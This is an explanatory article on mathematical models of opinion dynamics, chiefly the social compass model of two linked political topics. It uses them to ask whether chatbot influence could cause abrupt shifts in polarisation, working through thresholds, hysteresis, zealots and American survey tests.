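# Chatbots and abrupt shifts in political polarisation: what models of linked topics predict

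## Polarisation, linked topics and models of opinion change

Political polarisation is the division of a population into opposed camps of similar size. In the field of opinion dynamics, sociologists, physicists and computer scientists have spent decades building mathematical models of how such camps form and dissolve as people influence one another. Chatbots are a new source of influence. A chatbot that talks with a large part of a population and leans slightly in one direction may move each user's views only slightly. The population's views might then also shift slightly, or they might shift abruptly if people's influence on one another amplifies the small change.

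Research on opinion dynamics began to examine the effect of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only very recently, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). One of the first attempts, *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), places chatbots in a network of people who also influence each other. Its subject is false beliefs reinforced by chatbots, not politics, and it calculates the tipping point at which corrective evidence pulls the average opinion out of a shared delusion.

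### Why a small push can have a large result

Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. One of its examples is people leaving a lecture. If the lecture is boring, everyone may want to leave, but each person waits until enough others have gone that leaving won't be conspicuous. If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person walks out, which is enough for the second to follow, then the third, until the hall is empty. Granovetter did this arithmetic for a crowd on the edge of a riot.

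If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still walks out, but the other 99 stay in their seats because each is waiting for at least two people to leave. The outcomes differ even though the two audiences are the same by any ordinary description.

Now suppose a slight push lowers everyone's threshold in the second hall by one. Two people who were waiting for two others to leave now need only one. They follow the first person out and the rest come after them, so the number who leave rises from 1 to 100. The same push would not change how many leave a hall where one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have a threshold of 50. If people ignored each other and chose departure times spread evenly over a 100-minute lecture, a push that made everyone leave one minute earlier would leave about one more seat empty at any given moment.

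So the size of the push on each person does not determine the size of the result, and neither does the average threshold. Granovetter also modelled 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve around a mean of 25, and varied only the standard deviation. As it grew, the number who acted rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. He saw no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, which follows from the arithmetic.

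Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced the fixed thresholds with probabilities, so that a person sometimes acts a little too early or too late. Even a small amount of randomness removed most of the sensitivity to single missing people, because somebody usually fills the gap by chance. It could also set off a cascade in a group where no one was willing to go first. The lecture hall example shows that tipping is possible when people react to one another, but it gives no reason to think that any particular population is about to tip.

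### Camps, dislike and alignment

Researchers use "polarisation" to mean several different things. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field, find broad agreement only on the two ends of the scale. Polarisation on a single topic is greatest when two groups of equal size hold opposite extreme views and each group agrees internally. It is least when everybody holds the same view, whether moderate or extreme. The field has no standard measure for ranking the distributions of opinion in between.

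Affective polarisation is people's liking for their own political side and dislike of the other. *‘Them’ without ‘us’*, a study of Brazil, cites comparative work by Gidron, Adams and Horne that found it was only weakly associated with disagreement on issues across countries. A chatbot that brought people's views on taxation closer together could therefore leave their dislike of each other unchanged. The models discussed below concern views on issues, so applying their results to dislike would require further evidence.

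Two topics are aligned when a person's view on one predicts their view on the other. The papers usually call such opinions "correlated". When views on both topics are divided but unrelated, the topics are cross-cutting, or "uncorrelated". Suppose 100 people are asked about a higher petrol tax and compulsory military service, with 50 for and 50 against on each.

| Petrol tax | Military service | Aligned | Partly aligned | Cross-cutting |
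|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| For | Against | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Against | For | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Against | Against | 50 | 40 | 25 |

A pollster who asked about one topic at a time would find an even split on both topics in all three populations. Yet the first, aligned population has two camps, and the last, cross-cutting one has four. In the aligned population, each person shares both views with 49 of the other 99 people and neither view with the remaining 50. In the cross-cutting population, each person shares both views with 24 people, exactly one view with 50, and neither with 25.

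Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2022), in *Modeling Explosive Opinion Depolarization in Interdependent Topics*, found both patterns in the American National Election Studies, a survey of US opinion. Answers about whether religion guides a person's daily life, and about whether business owners may refuse service to same-sex couples on religious grounds, fell roughly into two camps. Answers about citizenship for the US-born children of unauthorised immigrants, and about sending troops to fight Islamic militants, fell into four. When plotting these answers, they left out every respondent whose combined opinion was weaker than the median, which probably makes the camps look more distinct than they are in the full sample.

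Some political scientists count alignment as part of polarisation because they consider a society more divided when people's opinions on one topic predict their opinions on the others. Keeping the two separate is more useful here because, in Ojer and his co-authors' social compass model, a population split into two camps and one split into four can respond quite differently to the same increase in social influence.

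### What an opinion-dynamics model contains

Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, reduce a model of opinion change to a network that fixes who hears whom, a starting opinion for each person, and a rule by which people revise their opinions after hearing others. Opinions are numbers, for instance +1 for "strongly for" and −1 for "strongly against". The modeller applies the rule repeatedly to see whether the population ends up in consensus, in opposed camps, or scattered.

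Those numbers should not be taken too literally. *Social Physics* (2026) says such models are useful mainly for isolating mechanisms. They help show what would happen if people influenced each other in a particular way, but finding out whether people do requires separate evidence.

The oldest rule is averaging. French and Harary worked on versions of it in the 1950s, and it usually carries the name of DeGroot, who published his in 1974. In each round, every person adopts a weighted average of the opinions they hear, their own included:

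$$x_i(t+1)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$'s opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. If influence can travel from anyone to anyone else, directly or through others, and people give some weight to their own current view, everyone ends in agreement. If everyone in the toy population weighs all 100 people equally, the 50 people at +1 and the 50 at −1 all move to 0 after one round.

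That is plainly too good at producing agreement, since real disagreements last. Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, from 1990, repairs this by letting people hold on to their first opinion while they listen:

$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-s_i)\,u_i$$

The new terms are $u_i$, the person's first opinion, and $s_i$, a number between 0 and 1 for how open the person is to others' opinions. At $s_i=1$ the rule becomes DeGroot's, and at $s_i=0$ the person's opinion never changes. If everyone in the toy population has $s_i=0.5$, the two sides move halfway towards each other and settle permanently at +0.5 and −0.5.

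Two properties of these rules matter for the chatbot question. First, final opinions change in proportion to first opinions. If everyone's first opinion were 0.02 higher, everyone's final opinion would also be 0.02 higher under either rule, so a small change can't set off a large one as it does in the emptying lecture hall. Second, as Shirzadi and colleagues note, DeGroot's rule treats each topic independently when applied to several at once. The aligned population, which started with two camps, and the cross-cutting one, which started with four, would therefore both end at 0 on petrol tax and at 0 on military service. Alignment can change the outcome only if the rule connects the topics.

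### Zealots, jumps and hysteresis

Conviction is how strongly a person holds to their initial position, and a zealot is a person with very high conviction. In an early model by Mobilia, from 2003, zealots favoured one opinion but sometimes left it, and could return to it on their own. Later papers mostly reserve the word for people who never change their opinion, as Starnini and colleagues recount. Ojer and colleagues use it for people with extreme opinions who are less likely than others to change their minds. It is simplest to treat a person who never changes as the limiting case of high conviction.

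A zealot's effect depends heavily on how strongly everyone else holds to their initial opinions. Consider a zealot at +1 who joins the toy population, whose average is 0, where everyone gives the zealot 1 per cent of their attention and spreads the rest evenly over the other 100. Under DeGroot's rule, the gap between the average and the zealot shrinks by 1 per cent each round. It halves after about 69 rounds, and the whole population eventually converges on +1. Giving the zealot a smaller share of attention would only delay this. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with everyone's openness at 0.5, the same zealot moves the average only to about 0.01.

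Neither of those changes involves a jump. A jump could occur as people's influence on one another grows stronger. Consensus can be measured on a scale from 0, when the camps cancel out, to 1, when everyone agrees. As influence increases, the polarised state may stop being stable. In a continuous transition, consensus then grows from 0 without a break, though perhaps steeply. In an abrupt transition, it jumps from 0 to a much higher value when influence passes a threshold. Physicists call abrupt transitions "first-order", and papers on opinion also call them "explosive".

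This threshold is a property of the population, unlike the personal thresholds in the lecture hall. The change is "abrupt" in the sense that passing the threshold even slightly is enough to cause all of it. The change itself may still take a long time, just as 100 people need a while to file through a door.

Abrupt transitions typically come with hysteresis, which means that a system's state depends on its past, so undoing the cause of a jump does not reverse the jump at the same point. The lecture hall also has this property if people may come back in when too few others are outside. In the second audience, a push that lowered every threshold by one emptied the room. If the push is withdrawn, the thresholds return to the values at which only one person wanted to leave. But nobody goes back in, because everyone now has 99 others outside, and even the most timid listener needs no more than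 that to stay out. Refilling the hall requires raising every threshold to one above its original value. The most timid person then goes back in, followed by the next most timid, until every seat is taken.

Jumps and hysteresis can occur even if, unlike in the example, some people can never be persuaded to leave. Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping*, included people who act in any case and people who never act. The final number of people acting then fell between the limits set by those two groups, rather than being all or nothing, but jumps and hysteresis could still occur. Both also occur in models of political opinion. Doniec, Lipiecki and Sznajd-Weron (2022), in *Consensus, Polarization and Hysteresis in the Three-State Noisy q-Voter Model*, studied a population of leftists, rightists and centrists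 in which people respond to small groups of others, and found hysteresis whenever those groups had more than one member.

With hysteresis, a shift in polarisation caused by a chatbot might persist after the chatbot is withdrawn. This would apply equally to depolarisation, the move from opposed camps to a shared position, and repolarisation, the move back to opposed camps.

### Two meanings of "interdependent"

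Papers on linked topics often call the topics "interdependent", in either of two senses. One is alignment, which means that views go together across people, so that those who favour the petrol tax also tend to favour military service. A survey is enough to measure this. The other is dynamic constraint, the extent to which someone who changes their mind about the tax also shifts on military service. Measuring it requires changing people's views on one topic and then asking about the other.

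Ojer and colleagues build alignment into their population's initial opinions. In a 2021 model by Baumann and colleagues, which Starnini and colleagues review, topics are linked through influence instead, so hearing another person's stance on one issue shifts the listener's view on a second. Alignment can also arise with no direct link between the topics. In a model by Flache and Mäs from the same review, it appears because people are drawn towards others who resemble them in fixed demographic traits, and those traits are already correlated.

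Suppose that, in the aligned population of 100, a chatbot changes the minds of 25 people in each camp about the petrol tax. If their views on military service stay the same, the population splits into four camps of 25, and views on the two topics are no longer aligned. If their views on military service change too, those 50 people have swapped camps, and there are still two camps of 50. A survey taken beforehand would give the same results in both cases.

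## A model in which polarisation on two topics can collapse suddenly

Ojer and colleagues designed the social compass model to connect two topics that the averaging rules treat separately. They kept Friedkin and Johnsen's pull towards a person's initial opinion, but represented each person's two opinions as a single direction, like a compass bearing, which other people can change.

### Turning two opinions into a direction

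Suppose $x$ is a person's opinion on a petrol tax and $y$ is their opinion on compulsory military service, each between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly for). An arrow from the centre of a graph to the point $(x, y)$ represents both opinions. The arrow's length is the person's conviction, $\rho=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$, and its angle is their orientation, $\theta$. Someone with opinions of 0.6 on the tax and 0.8 on military service has a conviction of 1 and an orientation of 53 degrees. Someone with opinions of −0.6 and −0.8 has the same conviction and the opposite orientation, 233 degrees.

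People who feel equally strongly about both topics lie on the diagonals. Those for both are at 45 degrees, those against the tax but for military service at 135, those against both at 225, and those for the tax but against military service at 315. Two people who agree on one topic and disagree on the other are therefore 90 degrees apart, and two who disagree on both are 180 degrees apart. The aligned population of 100 has camps of 50 at 45 and 225 degrees, while the cross-cutting population has a camp of 25 at each of the four angles.

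A person's conviction, which sets how strongly they resist influence, therefore also measures how extreme their opinions are. Ojer and colleagues cite psychological experiments to support this link. They also assume that conviction never changes, so influence can turn a person's arrow but can't shorten it.

### The equation of motion

Each person's orientation changes according to

$$\dot\theta_i=\rho_i\sin(\varphi_i-\theta_i)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$$

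The left-hand side is the speed at which person $i$ turns. On the right, $\rho_i\sin(\varphi_i-\theta_i)$ pulls the person back towards their initial orientation $\varphi_i$, more strongly if they have more conviction. The sum is the pull of everyone else. $N$ is the number of people, and $\lambda$ is the strength of social influence. Everyone influences everyone else, which Ojer and colleagues consider realistic only for small groups.

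Social influence and conviction affect people's final positions only through their ratio. Doubling both makes everyone turn twice as fast towards the same positions. We can therefore set everyone's conviction to 1 and measure social influence, $\lambda$, relative to it. A social influence of 2 then means that a population in full agreement can pull on a dissenter up to twice as hard as the dissenter's own initial opinion can.

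Using the sine is a strong assumption. It means that one person's pull on another is zero when their opinions point the same way, strongest when they are 90 degrees apart, and zero again at 180 degrees. So the person who moves you most shares one of your views and rejects the other, and a person who opposes you on both topics doesn't move you at all. There is some reason to expect this, since half-agreement gives people something to build on, but Ojer and colleagues offer no evidence that people respond this way. They justify the sine on mathematical grounds, because opinions are angles in their model and Kuramoto's well-known model of how oscillators synchronise uses the same function.

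In *Collective Dynamics of Coupled Oscillators with Random Pinning*, Strogatz, Marcus and colleagues (1989) studied a physical system with the same two pulls plus an external drive. They traced its jumps and hysteresis directly to the fact that the coupling repeats as the angle goes round the circle.

### Where people come to rest

To find the degree of consensus, give every person an arrow of length 1 in their current orientation and average the arrows. In the notation of complex numbers, which is a compact way to add arrows,

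$$re^{i\psi}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{i\theta_j}$$

The average arrow has length $r$ and direction $\psi$. If two equal camps point in opposite directions, $r$ is 0. If they are 90 degrees apart, $r$ is about 0.71, and if everyone points the same way, $r$ is 1.

This definition makes the model solvable, because the pulls of all $N$ people on person $i$ add up to a single sine:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)=r\sin(\psi-\theta_i)$$

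The population affects each person as a single individual would if they stood at $\psi$ and pulled with strength $\lambda r$. If the population's arrows cancel out, this pull is zero. Once the arrows begin to agree, the pull grows and brings them closer together, which strengthens the pull further.

A person stops turning when the two pulls balance:

$$\rho_i\sin(\varphi_i-\theta_i)=\lambda r\sin(\theta_i-\psi)$$

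Mirollo and Strogatz, in *Jump Bifurcation and Hysteresis in an Infinite-Dimensional Dynamical System of Coupled Spins*, solve the balance equation geometrically. One arrow has length $\rho_i$ and points in the direction $\varphi_i$, the person's initial opinion. A second arrow starts at the tip of the first, has length $\lambda r$ and points in the direction $\psi$. The person's opinion settles in the direction of the sum of the two arrows. This works because the parts of the two arrows perpendicular to their sum cancel, and those parts are the two sides of the balance equation.

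The sum reaches a distance of $\lambda r+\rho_i\cos(\varphi_i-\psi)$ in the population's direction, and the cosine rule gives its total length. Dividing the reach by the length gives the contribution of that person's unit arrow to the consensus. Averaged over everyone, the contributions must come to $r$:

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lambda r+\rho_i\cos(\varphi_i-\psi)}{\sqrt{(\lambda r)^2+2\lambda r\rho_i\cos(\varphi_i-\psi)+\rho_i^2}}$$

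This is the self-consistency equation. A level of consensus can last only if the pull it creates turns people just far enough to reproduce that level. When the initial orientations cancel out, $r=0$ is always a solution. The remaining questions are whether that state is stable and whether the equation has other solutions.

### Two camps: a continuous rise

In the aligned population, with everyone's conviction at 1, nobody is initially pulled by others. Half the population points the same way as any given person and half points exactly the opposite way, so the sine of the angle between them is zero in both cases.

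Now suppose something turns both camps one degree towards 135 degrees, which lies midway between them. Everybody's initial opinion pulls them back in proportion to that turn. The average arrow, which was zero, now has a small length and points at 135 degrees. It pulls everyone further that way with $\lambda$ times the strength of the backward pull. People return to where they were if $\lambda$ is below 1 and the disturbance grows if it is above 1, so the threshold $\lambda_c$ is 1.

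The self-consistency equation gives the final state. Both camps start at right angles to $\psi$, so the cosines are zero and what is left is

$$r=\frac{\lambda r}{\sqrt{(\lambda r)^2+1}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{\sqrt{\lambda^2-1}}{\lambda}$$

The degree of consensus is 0.14 at $\lambda=1.01$, 0.42 at 1.1, 0.60 at 1.25 and 0.87 at 2. The rise is steep but starts from zero, and consensus falls back along the same curve as $\lambda$ decreases.

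### Four camps: a jump

In the cross-cutting population, no direction is at right angles to all four camps. If a small consensus appears at 90 degrees, two of the camps are 45 degrees away from it and the other two are 135 degrees away. The pull on each person is then $\sin 45°$ times as strong as it would be at right angles, and each degree of turning adds less to the average arrow by the same factor. These two reductions together halve the feedback, so the polarised state persists until $\lambda$ reaches 2.

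Consensus then grows differently than in the two-camp case because people's responsiveness changes differently as they turn. In the aligned population, everyone starts at right angles to the emerging consensus, where a pull has the most effect, and becomes less responsive from then on, so growth slows. In the cross-cutting population, the two far camps start 135 degrees away and become more responsive as they turn towards the consensus. This outweighs the falling responsiveness of the two near camps, so a little consensus produces more than a proportional amount of further consensus.

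With $s=\sin 45°\approx 0.71$, the self-consistency equation becomes

$$r=\frac{\lambda r+s}{2\sqrt{(\lambda r)^2+2s\lambda r+1}}+\frac{\lambda r-s}{2\sqrt{(\lambda r)^2-2s\lambda r+1}}$$

The first fraction is for the near camps and the second is for the far camps. Unlike the equation for two camps, this one has no simple formula for its solution, but a computer solves it easily. As social influence rises, $r$ stays at 0 until $\lambda=2$ and then jumps to about 0.90. As social influence falls again, consensus persists below $\lambda=2$, with $r$ declining to about 0.61 at $\lambda\approx 1.53$ and then collapsing to 0.

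| Social influence (λ) | r, aligned | r, cross-cutting, λ rising | r, cross-cutting, λ falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2.1 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Ojer and colleagues found the same loop by simulation. They ran the model at a very low $\lambda$ until it settled, then repeatedly raised $\lambda$ slightly and ran the model again from where it had stopped. They then started from a high $\lambda$ and lowered it in the same way.

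When $\lambda$ is between 1.53 and 2, polarisation and consensus are both stable, and which one a population is in depends on its history. A large enough shock can also move it from one to the other without any change in social influence. At $\lambda=1.72$, for instance, the equation has a third, unstable solution at $r\approx 0.29$, between the polarised state at 0 and the consensus at 0.83. An outside event would have to create roughly this much agreement before a polarised population moved the rest of the way to consensus by itself.

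These results do not depend on having exactly four camps. Decades earlier, Mirollo and Strogatz analysed the same equation as a model of a disordered magnet, in which the atoms' preferred directions are spread evenly around the circle. They proved that consensus jumps up at a coupling of 2 and falls back from about 0.739 at a coupling of about 1.489. The jump is therefore mathematically well established, though the proof does not show that the model applies to people.

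Just above the threshold, the jump from polarisation to consensus happens slowly. In *Low-dimensional Dynamics of the Social Compass Model*, Sampson and Restrepo (2026) derived how fast consensus grows. When everyone's conviction is 1 and social influence is 5 per cent above the threshold, a small disturbance to the polarised state grows by about 5 per cent per unit of time, doubling roughly every 14 units. One unit is about how long a person free of social influence would take to undo two-thirds of a small deviation from their initial opinion. Strogatz and colleagues saw the same delay in simulations just above the threshold, where the population stayed close to its disordered state before it tipped.

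When social influence falls far enough, agreement collapses and the original four camps return exactly, because $\varphi_i$ keeps each person's starting position in the equation however long they have agreed. If real people came to regard the shared position as their own, a fall in social influence alone would not repolarise them.

### Between two camps and four

To cover intermediate cases, Ojer and colleagues let the four camps close up in pairs. Place two camps on either side of the 45-degree line, each at an angle $\varphi_0$ from it, and the other two in the same way around the 225-degree line. At $\varphi_0=45°$ this is the cross-cutting population. At $\varphi_0=0$ the pairs have merged into two aligned camps. With everyone's conviction at 1, the threshold is

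$$\lambda_c=\frac{1}{\cos^2\varphi_0}$$

which runs from 1 to 2. The transition changes type at $\varphi_0=\arcsin(1/\sqrt5)$, about 26.6 degrees, where the threshold is 1.25. Below that angle the rise is continuous and above it there is a jump.

The angle between camps is easier to compare with survey results when converted into a correlation. In this arrangement, the correlation between people's views on the two topics is $\cos 2\varphi_0$, so the dividing line falls at exactly 0.6, which is high for two survey questions. In this version of the model, then, polarisation can collapse abruptly even when the two topics are moderately linked.

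The value of 0.6 depends on how views are partly aligned. In the population of 100 with camps of 40, 10, 10 and 40, the camps stay on the diagonals and differ in size. The correlation is also 0.6, and Sampson and Restrepo's general formula again gives a threshold of 1.25. But the self-consistency equation now gives a mixture of the two behaviours, so a gradual start wouldn't rule out a later jump. Consensus rises continuously from 0 to about 0.47, then jumps to about 0.79 at a social influence of about 1.54.

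A cross-cutting population withstands twice as much social influence as an aligned one before its polarisation collapses, but the collapse is then larger, removing nearly all of the polarisation at once.

### The test on American survey data

Ojer and colleagues tested the model on opinions from the 2016 American National Election Studies. They formed 12 pairs from 12 questions and counted 49,380 valid responses. This total includes the same people many times, since the sample was 4,271 people according to ICPSR's *ANES 2016 Time Series Study*. The researchers looked for questions on which most respondents gave extreme answers, and kept the ten pairs whose initial degree of consensus was below 0.2. They used the other two pairs for comparison. One of these, about feminism and whether women appreciate what men do for them, is an example of real consensus and has an $r$ of 0.543. A jump to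 0.90 would be extreme by comparison.

The survey supplies only the starting opinions. Ojer and colleagues convert each respondent's two answers into an initial orientation and a conviction, then simulate how opinions change from there. They do not measure social influence. They suggest that surveys could do so, but in this test they just vary $\lambda$.

For five aligned pairs, they measured the level of social influence at which the simulated population began to agree. This level approximately matched the one their formula predicts. The comparison checks the formula, which assumes that conviction and orientation are unrelated, though they may be related in real answers.

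They then looked at the type of transition, using only respondents whose conviction was at or above the median.

| Pair of questions | Starting opinions | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| Religious guidance in daily life; refusing wedding services to same-sex couples | Aligned | Continuous |
| Wall on the Mexican border; refusing wedding services | Aligned | Continuous |
| 2010 health care law; refusing wedding services | Aligned | Continuous |
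| 2010 health care law; bathrooms for transgender people | Aligned | Continuous |
| Citizenship for US-born children of unauthorised immigrants; ground troops against Islamic militants | Cross-cutting | Abrupt |
| 2010 health care law; religious guidance | Cross-cutting | Abrupt |
| Government action on rising temperatures; ground troops | Cross-cutting | Abrupt |
| Religious guidance; ground troops | Cross-cutting | Abrupt |

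The pattern agrees with the theory in all eight cases. Because real answers are scattered, this agreement shows that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on opinions forming perfectly neat camps. It is much weaker evidence on whether American opinion would change abruptly.

The main difficulty is the filter, which removes the less committed half of the respondents. This brings the sample closer to equal conviction, the case in which the hysteresis is largest. In the idealised four-camp model, Ojer and colleagues found that the jump disappears if enough people have weak convictions. All the abrupt transitions they report for survey data come from filtered samples, so polarisation might have changed continuously in the full set of respondents.

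The sorting into aligned and cross-cutting pairs is also imprecise. It is based on the shape of the plotted answers, with no stated cut-off for the correlation, and the paper's supplement describes the pair on health care and bathrooms as uncorrelated in one place and correlated in another. The question on religion fits the model badly. The possible answers are that religion provides "some", "quite a bit" or "a great deal" of guidance, and rescaling them to run from −1 to +1 makes "some" the exact opposite of "a great deal". The question is also about a person's own life, and a neighbour's view on military intervention seems unlikely to change the answer.

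No real population is perfectly balanced. Sampson and Restrepo added a small extra group at one angle to a four-camp population. They found that some consensus then exists at every level of social influence and begins to grow before the threshold. The transition becomes smoother as the imbalance increases.

### What the model counts as consensus

The degree of consensus, $r$, is zero whenever orientations cancel out, whether or not the population has opposed camps. Sampson and Restrepo point out that orientations covering the circle evenly also give $r=0$. Such a population has every combination of views in equal numbers and no camps. The even spread in Mirollo and Strogatz's magnet is an example.

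The other end of the scale raises a bigger problem. Ojer and colleagues describe the model's consensus as a positive solution because it forms midway between the camps and neither initial opinion prevails, but on a circle, a midway position is not a compromise.

Sampson and Restrepo use abortion rights and gun control as an example of aligned topics. One camp favours both, at 45 degrees, and the other opposes both, at 225. The midpoints between them are 135 degrees, where people oppose abortion rights and support gun control, and 315 degrees, where they hold the reverse views. Nobody in the model's two camps held either combination, and few people would in a real population with strongly aligned views. The two outcomes imply opposite policies, yet they are equally likely in the model, and an arbitrarily small disturbance determines which one occurs.

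Suppose it is 135 degrees. At $\lambda=1.25$ each camp has turned 37 degrees and $r$ is 0.60. The first camp cares almost exclusively about gun control, with an opinion of 0.99 on it and 0.14 on abortion rights (both started at 0.71). The second camp cares almost exclusively about abortion rights, with an opinion of −0.99 on them and −0.14 on gun control. A pollster asking only "for or against?" would still find a 50–50 split on both topics until $r$ reaches 0.71, at $\lambda\approx 1.41$. Just above this point, each camp crosses over on the topic it had been losing interest in, and the pollster would find the whole population against abortion rights and for gun control. So a change that is continuous in the model's measure could look abrupt in a simple poll. People within a real camp have different orientations, so they would cross over at different moments.

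The outcome amounts to a trade in which each camp keeps one of its two views and reverses the other. Political parties make such trades knowingly, to get something in return, whereas the people in the model just follow the average. Having a majority makes little difference to where the camps meet. With a 51–49 split and a social influence of 2, the meeting point moves less than three degrees towards the larger camp.

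The cross-cutting case involves no trade. If consensus forms at 90 degrees in the population divided over the petrol tax and military service, everyone ends up in favour of military service. Just after the jump at $\lambda=2$, the two camps that already supported it stand at 0.96. The two that opposed it, which make up half the population, have reversed their view, moving from −0.71 to 0.84. On the tax, people stay on their original side but hold their views less strongly. The consensus could equally have formed against military service, or for or against the tax.

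The equation contains only differences between angles, so rotating all the angles by the same amount changes nothing, and it does not matter which direction stands for which topic. This has another odd consequence. Ojer and colleagues place the two camps at 0 and 180 degrees, which, read literally, means that people disagree about the petrol tax and have no opinion on military service. Above the threshold, that population would become neutral on the tax and almost unanimous for or against military service.

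All of these results depend on the model's assumption that each person's conviction is fixed. Because an arrow can't shorten, it can't pass through the centre of the compass, where moderate people are, and can only rotate around it. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, the same two camps would move towards each other through the centre and become more moderate on both topics. Ojer and colleagues acknowledge that people's conviction probably does change as their orientation changes, and they list fixed conviction among the model's limitations.

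The transition is a "depolarisation" in the narrow sense that the opposed camps disappear and people move towards a shared position. The term is misleading if it suggests that people have become less extreme. During the transition, survey answers would show strong opinions in combinations that used to be rare, or a strong majority on one topic alongside weaker opinions on the other, rather than a drift towards the middle of the scale on both topics.

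## How zealots, social networks and the number of topics move the threshold

The thresholds of 1 for two camps and 2 for four apply to a population in which everyone has the same conviction and influences everyone else, and in which there are only two topics. No real population is like this, and each departure changes the threshold, the size of the jump, or both.

### Stubborn people and indifferent people

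Sampson and Restrepo give the threshold for any mix of convictions, provided that conviction is unrelated to orientation:

$$\lambda_c=\frac{2}{E[1/\rho]\,\left(1+\left|E[e^{-2i\varphi}]\right|\right)}$$

$E$ is the average over the population. The second average measures alignment. Doubling every angle makes opposite orientations coincide, so this average has length 1 for two opposite camps and 0 for four camps at right angles.

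The threshold depends on people's conviction, $\rho$, only through the average of $1/\rho$. When a slight consensus appears, someone with half the conviction turns twice as far before the pull of their conviction balances the pull of the consensus, and the threshold depends on the average of everyone's turns.

The average of $1/\rho$ gives most weight to people with little conviction. Suppose everyone in the aligned population of 100 starts with a conviction of 1. If ten people's conviction drops to 0.1, the average rises to 1.9 and the threshold falls from 1 to 0.53. If those ten instead become zealots who never move, their $1/\rho$ is zero, so the average falls to 0.9 and the threshold rises only to 1.11.

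If a share $z$ of the population are zealots, who never change camp, and they are spread evenly over the camps, the threshold rises by the factor $1/(1-z)$. With 20 per cent zealots it rises by a quarter, from 1 to 1.25 for two camps and from 2 to 2.5 for four. It doubles when zealots make up 50 per cent of the population.

Zealots also limit how much consensus can form, because their arrows continue to cancel each other out. With 20 per cent zealots and a social influence of 2, the aligned population reaches a consensus of 0.62 instead of 0.87. In the cross-cutting population, the jump still happens but ends at 0.72 instead of 0.90, and the agreement then collapses when social influence falls to about 1.9. So these zealots don't remove the hysteresis, although zealots can do so in other models. According to Starnini and colleagues, Mobilia found that a voter model, where people copy the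 opinions of those around them, has two stable states only below a critical density of zealots.

If all 20 zealots belong to the first of the two aligned camps, the threshold is still 1.25, since they resist just as much as before. But at a social influence of 2, the consensus forms about 70 degrees from their camp instead of 90, so they draw it only partway towards their views.

### When mixed convictions remove the jump

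Ojer and colleagues varied the spread of convictions by making the number of people with conviction $\rho$ proportional to $\rho^\alpha$, up to a maximum conviction of 1. At $\alpha=0$, all levels of conviction are equally common. As $\alpha$ grows, more people have convictions close to the maximum.

Solving the model's equation for the cross-cutting population shows that the jump disappears when $\alpha$ is below about 0.7. At $\alpha=1$, the population still jumps, but only to about 0.62.

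When everyone's convictions are equally strong, the jump occurs because members of the two far camps all become more responsive together as they turn towards the consensus. When convictions vary, people become more responsive at different times. The least committed turn fully towards even a very weak consensus and then can't strengthen it any further, while the most committed have barely moved.

At $\alpha=0$ so many people have almost no conviction that the threshold disappears. Ojer, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2025), in *Social Network Heterogeneity Promotes Depolarization of Multidimensional Correlated Opinions*, solved this case for aligned topics:

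$$r=\frac{1}{\lambda\sinh(1/\lambda)}$$

Some consensus exists at every level of social influence, but very little when influence is weak. It is 0.001 at $\lambda=0.1$, 0.15 at 0.25 and 0.55 at 0.5. A threshold of zero therefore doesn't mean that polarisation is about to collapse.

The value of $\alpha$ in real surveys casts some doubt on the claim that depolarisation would be abrupt. Before filtering the American survey data, Ojer and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at roughly 0 for the questions on birthright citizenship and ground troops, their main example of an abrupt transition. At that value, the idealised four-camp model predicts a continuous change. Their other estimates are higher, about 1 for ground troops and wedding services and well above 1 for religious guidance and wedding services. However, the religious guidance and wedding services pair is aligned, so it changes continuously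 anyway.

### How long depolarisation takes

Two populations with the same threshold can depolarise at very different speeds. If social influence exceeds the threshold by a small fraction $\Delta$, Sampson and Restrepo show that a slight consensus grows at the rate

$$g\approx\Delta\,\frac{E[1/\rho]}{E[1/\rho^2]}$$

In their example, a share $s/(1+s)$ of the population has a high conviction, $s$, and everyone else has a low one, $1/s$. The average of $1/\rho$ is then 1 whatever the value of $s$, so the threshold never changes. The growth rate does:

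$$g\approx\frac{\Delta}{(s^2-s+1)/s}$$

The paper prints the denominator without the brackets, as $s^2-s+1/s$, but averaging $1/\rho^2$ over the distribution it describes gives the version above. At $s=11$, the growth rate is about $\Delta/10$, whereas the printed formula gives about $\Delta/110$.

| s | Make-up of the population | Growth rate | Doubling time at 5% above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
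| 1 | Everyone has conviction 1 | Δ | 14 units |
| 11 | 11 in 12 have conviction 11, 1 in 12 has 1/11 | Δ/10 | 140 units |
| 100 | 100 in 101 have conviction 100, 1 in 101 has 1/100 | Δ/99 | 1,370 units |

Nobody knows how long a unit of model time is for real people. If it were a month, the doubling times would be about one year, 12 years and 114 years.

The delay occurs because conviction also determines how quickly a person settles. Someone with a conviction of 1/11 eventually turns 11 times as far as someone with a conviction of 1, but takes 11 times as long. At $s=11$, these weakly committed people produce nearly all of the population's initial response, so the population as a whole responds at their pace.

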